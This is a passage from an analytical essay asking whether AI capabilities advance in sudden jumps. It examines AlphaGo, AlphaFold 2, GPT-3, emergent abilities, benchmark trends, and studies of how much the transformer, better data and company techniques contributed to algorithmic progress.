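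Earlier Go programs had far fewer resources than DeepMind's. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on its project, while Facebook had one or two working on its rival program.

AlphaGo's jump came largely from a rich company entering a small field. Yudkowsky is right that its ability rose faster than its technique improved, but money explains a good part of the difference. This fits Christiano's view of where jumps happen and makes AlphaGo weak evidence about AI as a whole.

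AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, looks more like the product of an insight. It started from random moves and learned by playing against itself, without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. But DeepMind had built another version between these two.

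| Version | Date | Elo rating | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

The best rating rose by about 114 points a month between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Master, but by only about 36 points a month between Master and AlphaGo Zero. Zero was therefore weaker than the trend from earlier versions would have predicted. Learning without human games was an advance in technique, but Master had already used nearly the same algorithm with human data added.

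The later versions needed much less hardware to play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this first to better chips and then to better algorithms. In one comparison, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Training still took a great deal of computation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, or roughly tenfold a year.

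### How wide the human range is

AlphaGo Zero's training record also shows how much extra computing power it takes to get from good human play to superhuman play. If that amount is very small, AI could pass through the human range quickly even without a break in the trend.

Ryan Greenblatt based the estimate he later put to Byrnes on this record. He notes in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program's rating rose from 2,400, around the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best human. Its total training compute slightly less than tripled in that time. Greenblatt puts the gain at about 1.9 standard deviations of human ability, where one standard deviation is the gap between a median player and one who beats 84 per cent of players.

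At face value, that is about four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt thinks this is probably too fast. A program often improves abruptly late in a run because of the way engineers adjust its training, and DeepMind's strongest version used a bigger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He settles on two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase, which gives his figure of 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled player to one far beyond the best human.

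The time needed to cross the range depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows tenfold each year, a 30- to 300-fold increase takes about 18 to 30 months. If it only doubles every two years, the same increase takes 10 to 16 years. A company that uses ten times as much compute for each new model would have only one or two models within the range, so a steady trend could seem sudden to people.

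Brundage made a similar point about hardware before the match with Lee Sedol. He suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, cheaper chips might have taken the same method from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. That leap would have come from a hardware overhang and required no new insight at that moment.

AI has taken much longer to cross the full human range, from beginners up. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that it took more than 30 years in Go, and AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), estimates about 49 years for chess. In Atari video games, by contrast, Brundage found that AI was near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before its average score reached about six times the human one. The width of the human range varies by skill, and any estimate of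 it depends on whether the range starts at beginners or at trained players.

Greenblatt's lower estimate for language models comes partly from exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times as much compute. He says the margins of error are huge.

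Placing an AI on a human scale is also somewhat artificial. One of the first things human beginners learn in Go is the "ladder", a simple capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only much later in its training, after learning far subtler ideas.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest candidate for a jump. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the order of the units. They test their methods every two years in a competition called CASP, using proteins whose shapes other scientists have worked out but not yet published.

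The main score runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains that the organisers lay the predicted shape over the real one, find the percentage of units within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, and average the four percentages. Random predictions get about 20, and anything above 90 is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

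*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes slow progress in the late 2000s and early 2010s. The best method's median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

The size of the jump depends on which years count as the earlier trend. Between 2016 and 2018 the score rose by about 9.5 points a year. At that rate, the 28 points that AlphaFold 2 added equal about three years of progress made in two, a discontinuity of only about one year. But the 2016–2018 rise includes the first AlphaFold, which was itself a departure from the earlier trend. If the score had been rising by one point a year before 2016, the 47 points gained by 2020 would equal 47 years of progress made in four, a discontinuity of 43 years spread over two steps.

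Expert forecasts fall between these figures. After the 2018 competition, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on the same problem, predicted in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the field might get the general shapes right within about four years. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalled that he had expected fully accurate predictions for most proteins only in the late 2020s, so by his reckoning AlphaFold 2 was seven or eight years early. He had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

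In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of the rest of the field, with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms against the runner-up's 2.8. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found only four proteins on which another group did better. The other groups had also improved a lot and had overtaken the first AlphaFold, but they were still roughly one competition behind.

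Extra compute explains less of this than it does for AlphaGo. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system was trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at full speed, those cores could have done only about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, a fortieth of what GPT-3's training took. AlphaFold's compute was a lot for a university laboratory but modest for a technology company. The paper has 34 authors, so DeepMind's effort was larger than the compute alone suggests.

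AlphaFold 2's advance came mainly from combining several ideas about method. The designers let the network read the raw sequences of related proteins instead of a statistical summary, had it produce the final shape directly, and made it refine its own answers repeatedly. They also trained it partly on its own most confident predictions. When Jumper and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, they found that many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. AlphaFold 2 shows that AI can jump without one key insight, when a strong team combines a number of good ideas before anybody else does.

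Usefulness also rose more abruptly than accuracy. In the transcript of his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first AlphaFold was not. About two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions in 2020 were as good as laboratory results. Usefulness jumped because accuracy crossed a threshold, and people knew in advance roughly where that threshold lay.

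No further leaps followed on the same measure. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, accuracy on single proteins rose slightly by 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024, probably because there was little left to gain.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 came out in 2020, about 15 months after GPT-2. OpenAI trained it with about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2. The design changed very little, so nearly all the improvement came from scale.

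GPT-3 didn't use an unusual amount of compute for a large AI project. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* places it on the existing trend. By common estimates, AlphaGo Zero had used about as much compute three years earlier, which would put GPT-3 below a trend of tenfold growth a year. But GPT-3 would have looked like a break from the trend to somebody who looked only at the falling price of chips. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it takes about 13 years for the same budget to buy a hundred times as much compute. OpenAI achieved a hundredfold increase in 15 months by spending far more.

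GPT-3's accuracy at predicting text was also close to what researchers expected from an earlier trend. A few months before, a team at OpenAI had found that a language model's average prediction error, known as its loss, falls by about the same percentage each time compute is multiplied by ten. On that trend, a hundred times more compute cuts the loss by about a fifth.

Some skills appeared much more abruptly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit sums right and less than a tenth of the harder ones. The full version, with 175 billion parameters, got nearly all the two-digit sums right and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. Results like these persuaded many researchers that larger models could suddenly acquire new abilities.

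### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, models typically do no better than chance on such a task up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Wei's examples included arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. If abilities really appear like this, nobody can predict what the next model will do by testing the current one.

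In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that harsh scoring can produce the same pattern. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets the mark only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it solves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the problems. If it improves to 95 per cent per step, it solves about 60 per cent. With one mark for each correct step, its average score would rise only from 8 to 9.5 out of ten.

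A test also creates an apparent jump when it turns a smooth quantity into a pass or a fail. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises gradually with its size, but the test result jumps from 0 to 1 because it records only whether the score exceeds a cut-off.

Small tests make the problem worse. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of 100 problems, so it looks as if it can't solve any. Schaeffer's team found that many sudden leaps became smooth curves when they gave partial credit or used more test questions. They also created apparent leaps in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh measure.

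Later work has found that the choice of scoring measure doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks, such as modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, where the jumps remain under other measures. It also criticises a formula that Schaeffer's team used to detect jumps, which divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the median step from one model to the next. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent have steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, so the formula gives 85 ÷ 10, or 8.5. That was too low to count as emergence, though most people would call the 70-point step a jump.

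In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. They found that results on some exams stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. The break remained when they scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by pass or fail. Since loss falls smoothly with compute, this would be a threshold in the model's ability itself.

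Luck in training can also make progress look abrupt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment with many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On tasks such as adding long numbers, the models fell into two groups, one that had more or less learned the task and one that hadn't, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. Suppose 5 per cent of small models learn a skill and 50 per cent of larger ones do. A company that trains one model of each size could easily see the skill appear suddenly, even though only the probability of learning it had changed.

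*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in a single model's vocabulary and word length, among other things. Christiano already accepts such changes, because they happen inside one system rather than across the field.

The harsh measure is often the one that matters, so the 2023 finding doesn't rule out sudden abilities, though it is sometimes taken to. A customer can't use a tax return with nine correct steps out of ten. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues along these lines that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. Even if each step improves smoothly, the number of finished tax returns can rise suddenly. Schaeffer's result therefore makes leaps easier to forecast for anyone who measures the steps, but it doesn't make their effects smaller.

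### Task length and combined scores

AI has progressed very quickly since 2024, partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. To look for jumps, we need measures that cover several years and include questions that are still difficult for the newest models.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that each AI completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that this length had risen from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months overall and about every four months since 2024. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the trend looks smooth but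 deny that this makes the results tame or predictable.

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years. A jump equal to ten years of progress would mean going directly from a model that could do one-hour tasks to one that could do tasks lasting 70 working years. The absence of a jump that large is almost no evidence that progress is gradual, so it makes more sense to look for jumps equal to months of progress.

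METR's data show no clear jump of even a year's progress. Early in 2026, METR estimated a task length of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a likely range of 6 to 98 hours. Doubling every four months from one hour in February 2025 gives eight hours a year later, which is within that range. The range was so wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so a jump in 2026 would be hard to see on this measure.

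The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into one index. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, much as examiners do when students sit different exams. Epoch can then replace tests that have become too easy with new ones and still compare newer models with older ones.

Epoch reported in late 2025 that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024, and by about 15 points a year after that. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about five months after the estimated change. But the estimated date is imprecise, so reasoning models could well be part of the cause, along with heavier spending on the kind of training that produces them.

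Progress sped up without a discontinuity. After two years at the faster rate, the index would be 14 points above the old trend, slightly less than two years of progress at the old rate, and many separate models would have contributed to that gain. So reasoning models may be an important insight and still have raised the index gradually.

### Paid work and new puzzles

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

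Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, scored about 21 per cent. If the best score had been rising linearly until then, it was gaining about 1.7 points a month, and Claude Fable 5.2 added a year's worth of progress in two months, a discontinuity of ten months. If the score had been rising exponentially, it was doubling about every three and a half months, and the discontinuity is only about six weeks.

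The second reading seems more natural for a score that started so low, but three points are too few to decide. The trend is steep either way, and the scoring probably makes it steeper, because a client who needs a finished animation gives no credit for a mostly finished one.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

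This apparent jump is mostly an effect of a new test. The designers looked for puzzles that people find easy and current AI can't do, so scores started near zero, and even a general improvement that was already under way would look like a jump. Nobody knows how the models of 2023 or 2024 would have done on ARC-AGI-3 with more lenient scoring, so there is no earlier trend to measure a discontinuity against. The 30-point gap between the two set-ups also shows how much scores depend on the software around a model.

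Scores on an older version of the test, the original ARC puzzles from 2019, are a better candidate for a jump. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o scored only about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with far more computing power. At the earlier pace of about 5 points in four years, going from 5 to 76 per cent would have taken more than 50 years.

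But other researchers had built programs specially for the puzzles, and the best of these scored higher than GPT-4o. Some used language models to write and test thousands of possible solutions. The best score from such programs had risen from about 20 per cent in 2020 to just over 50 per cent in 2024, or about 8 points a year. At that rate, o3's lead of about 22 points over them amounted to less than three years of progress. It was a large jump for general-purpose language models but a much smaller one for AI as a whole, as Christiano would expect.

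AI is also taking less time to do well on new tests. It took about five years to reach roughly human scores on the first set of ARC puzzles. On the second set, o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent 18 months later. The third set took eight months. Each new test was meant to be harder for AI than the last, so the shorter times suggest that progress really did accelerate, although they can't show whether it came in jumps.

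### Long-open problems in mathematics

AI solved its first famous mathematical problems in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with the model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the study of how hard calculations are to approximate, and in November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

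Measures of AI's mathematical ability rose steeply but in stages, although a count of the famous problems AI has solved would show an enormous jump. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. By January 2026 they were solving some of the less-studied problems that Erdős left unsolved. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, the best models scored under 2 per cent in late 2024. They had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

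This sequence is consistent with ability improving fairly smoothly and results jumping once ability passes a threshold. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so the chance of a correct proof rises much faster than the accuracy of each step. If a proof has 100 steps, raising the accuracy of each from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance that the whole proof is correct from 0.6 to 37 per cent. Real proofs are less mechanical than this, and an AI can correct its mistakes or make many attempts, but this only changes where the threshold is.

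Steady progress can also look like a jump when it is measured by famous open problems. The best mathematicians have not been able to solve these problems, so many of them are just beyond the limit of human ability. Because they have accumulated for decades, an AI that passes that limit may solve several within months, even if its ability grows at a constant rate.

The evidence doesn't rule out a jump in ability, though. Some of the proofs came from models that the companies hadn't released, so outsiders can't compare those models' performance with the earlier trend. If an unreleased model were far better at mathematics than its predecessor, and not just slightly more reliable, that would be a discontinuity in the ordinary sense.

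The smoothness of the earlier scores also didn't give people much warning. Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. He had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, and he predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026.

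## What experiments and statistics say about key insights in language models

Test scores show how fast AI improved, but not which ideas improved it. Hanson asked people who disagree with him for data showing that gains in AI software are unusually uneven. Researchers now have roughly this kind of data for language models. They have rebuilt models without particular innovations to see how much each one mattered, and compared hundreds of finished models statistically.

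The transformer is the obvious candidate for a key insight in language models. Researchers at Google published this network design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word.

### What an idea is worth in compute

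Researchers compare ideas by how much training compute they save. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a developer needs 600 units of compute to reach a given score with the old method and 200 with the new one, the gain is three.

The gain may depend on the size of the training run. Suppose the new method needs 50 units of computation where the old one needs 100, but only 1,000 where the old one needs 10,000. The gain is then a factor of two on the small run and ten on the large one. Researchers can write the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) operations matches the old method with *C*. An idea is scale-dependent if *f* changes with *C*. Somebody who tried such an idea only on small runs could badly underestimate it.

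### Removing innovations one at a time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

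| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer formula inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues tested changes that developers had made to language models since 2017, and none gave even a twofold gain in compute efficiency. When they undid four changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times they expected from the separate gains. They compare undoing a change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the new parts, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

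Small improvements like these could not explain a 22,000-fold gain, so Gundlach and colleagues studied the switch from LSTMs to transformers by training both designs at a range of sizes.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Some prediction error is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess the next word. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19 per cent of the remaining avoidable error for transformers, but only about 14 per cent for LSTMs. This difference accumulates, so an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

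The fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352 times at that of 2023 runs. But the four later changes to the transformer hardly affected how quickly error fell as compute grew.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent idea, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their rule gives a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The team that trained Chinchilla found in 2022 that model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. The two rules give similar results on small runs but diverge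 on large ones. By 2023 the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, if developers really had been following the earlier advice.

Because gains multiply, the fairest way to divide them up is by doublings. A 352-fold gain is about 8.5 doublings.

| | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 8.5 | 72 per cent |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16 per cent |
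| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12 per cent |
| All together | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100 per cent |

Two ideas therefore account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Most of the last row comes from an estimate in other papers that "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word, double efficiency. That estimate may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times on large runs, with the gain growing as compute increases. If the right figure is 7, the transformer's share falls from 72 to about 63 per cent, and mixture-of-experts becomes a third major contributor.

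### How far the extrapolation stretches

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 estimate, criticizes the extrapolation of the experiments' curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The slopes measured on small models may change at larger scales.

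The total is very sensitive to that slope. If the difference between the two designs' slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, instead of being 3,360. A cruder version of this check, in which the altered curve no longer matches the losses that Gundlach and colleagues measured, gives a range from 17 to more than 2 million. An earlier version of their work implied a total above 20,000, for somewhat larger runs. But the same two ideas provide most of the gain in all these checks, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

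Better training settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and transformers may have a bigger advantage on long passages. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and everything developers introduced after 2023.

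### Why an earlier study gave the transformer a fifth

Ho and colleagues reached a very different figure for the transformer, using published results for 231 language models. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it learned from, and the year it came out. The formula implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. When they added a term for transformers, they estimated that the transformer had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. Counted in doublings, that is about 20 per cent of the algorithmic progress in their data.

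Much of the disagreement comes from the formula Ho and colleagues chose. They assumed that a transformer cuts the avoidable loss by the same percentage at every scale, which makes its compute-equivalent gain almost constant. The formula gives 6.6 for a training run of 10²² operations and 7.2 for one a thousand times larger. If the transformer's advantage in fact grew with scale, the extra gain could only appear in the formula as part of the general improvement from year to year.

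Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing until 2025 except to use more compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the method would give an estimate of tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018.

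Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that measured progress depends on the reference model. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but the same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

Ho and colleagues had warned that gains might depend on scale. In his later essay, Ho accepts that this probably explains part of the rapid progress they measured, and that much of the rest may have come from better data. He also mentions that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence alone can't explain.

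The experiments are better suited to isolating one innovation, because Ho and colleagues had to compare models that differed in many ways at once. But their data include much larger models. The transformer's true share is probably well above a fifth, though the 72 per cent figure is less certain than it looks in the table.

### Few ideas, but no sudden leap

These results give some support to the idea of a secret sauce, because a few ideas in the design of language models seem to have mattered far more than all the rest. Except for the transformer, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit Hanson's picture of many small gains.

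AI performance nevertheless didn't leap when the transformer appeared. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in training was doubling about every six months. At that rate, growth in compute alone produces a 77-fold gain in just over three years. If algorithms were also doubling in efficiency every eight months, the same gain takes less than two years. So even if the whole 77-fold gain had arrived on one day in 2017, it would have equaled two or three years of progress at the usual rate, well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

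The transformer's advantage became four or five times larger by 2023, but only as developers paid for bigger training runs. At a fixed, small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years. The transformer resembles the hypothetical insight that takes engineers ten years to exploit fully.

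*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would not make AI's abilities jump until someone had more compute.

But scale-dependence would make a late discovery more abrupt. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the first developer to try it in a large run could have gained a factor of 352 at once, equal to about four years of growth in compute. Forethought describes a hypothetical algorithm that would bring a threefold gain if somebody found it today but a hundredfold gain if they found it later, when training runs are larger. This is the overhang Ngo describes, and it would keep growing with the size of training runs until somebody found the algorithm.

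The same property makes such an idea harder to miss. Once training runs are large enough, even a badly built transformer beats a good LSTM by a wide margin, so Forethought doubts that researchers could have overlooked it for long. That argument holds only if somebody tests the idea on a large run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea could even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who screen ideas on small models, because large runs are expensive, would reject it, so a valuable insight could plausibly stay hidden even in a well-funded field.

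### Byrnes's reading of the same evidence

Byrnes thinks these results support his forecast. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer itself, have made training perhaps ten times more efficient. He thinks this favours the view that once people seriously pursue an approach, they soon get close to the best it can do. If so, brain-like AI might not need the long period of efficiency improvements that Greenblatt expects. He adds that the analogy with language models is not strong evidence either way.

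Byrnes gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019. Nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs about $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. Leaving out the cheaper hardware, training improved a hundredfold in the seven years after GPT-2, which itself came after the key insight.

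Byrnes can set aside the factor of 8, because he expects brain-like AI not to depend on training data for its abilities. That leaves a factor of about 12, which is small compared with the gains Greenblatt has in mind. But the transformer's advantage became so large only with vastly more compute, whereas Byrnes predicts a method that needs very little. No insight in the history of language models has been like that.

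### Better data after the transformer

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, studied what improved once everybody was using transformers. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

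The oldest collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to pick out pages likely to improve a model. These gains averaged about 50 per cent a year, though not every new collection was better than the last. As in the earlier experiments, the gains didn't fully multiply. Together, the newest text and the newest recipe were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, rather than the 44 times that multiplying their separate gains would give.

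So the years after the transformer look more like Hanson's account, with several moderate improvements and no second idea of the same importance. But Patel and Han used small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text, while large models can also learn from a lot of mediocre text. Many changes to the recipes also keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure. An idea that helps only at the largest scales would have looked unimportant in this experiment.

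### Companies' own secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the phrase in another sense. They wanted to know whether leading companies have private techniques that give them an advantage. They gathered test scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

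log-odds of a correct answer = constant + *b* × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect measures progress that the whole field shares, and the developer effect measures what one company does better than others. The rest is specific to the model. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

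For the best models, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, scored 30 per cent after a correction for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end, scored 85 per cent and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. The improvement was about 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta. Relative to Llama, GPT-4.5 did 1.3 worse than those factors predict.

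That last number may partly reflect poor data, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute and the figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. If that estimate is too high, GPT-4.5 would look less efficient than it is, and the analysis would attribute too much progress to compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier.

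Further down the range, technique mattered much more. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the small companies used as the baseline. Within the same company, models near the top of the efficiency range got about 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom. Shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the whole period.

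Developers can gain a large efficiency advantage without a clever algorithm by training a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model, so some of the apparent 61-fold advantage may come from compute used on a larger one.

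These company secrets are weak evidence about whether general intelligence depends on a key insight. Nearly all the developers were building on the transformer, so its advantage doesn't show up as a difference between companies. The benefit of scaling a transformer instead of an LSTM is already included in the number *b*, so it appears in the equation as an effect of compute. It can therefore be true both that compute drove the frontier and that one idea made the compute so productive.

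The results bear on Hanson's worry that a small team with an unexpected insight could leave everybody else behind. Up to March 2025, the developers with the largest measured efficiency advantages mostly used them to make good small models, and the best models came from the companies with the most compute. A new insight could still put a small team ahead, but the data contain no example of this. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they added these models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still most of it.

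### Was learning to reason one insight or many?

The most important advance missing from all these studies is reasoning training. A developer gives a language model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out long attempts, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Forethought says this is probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the past few years.

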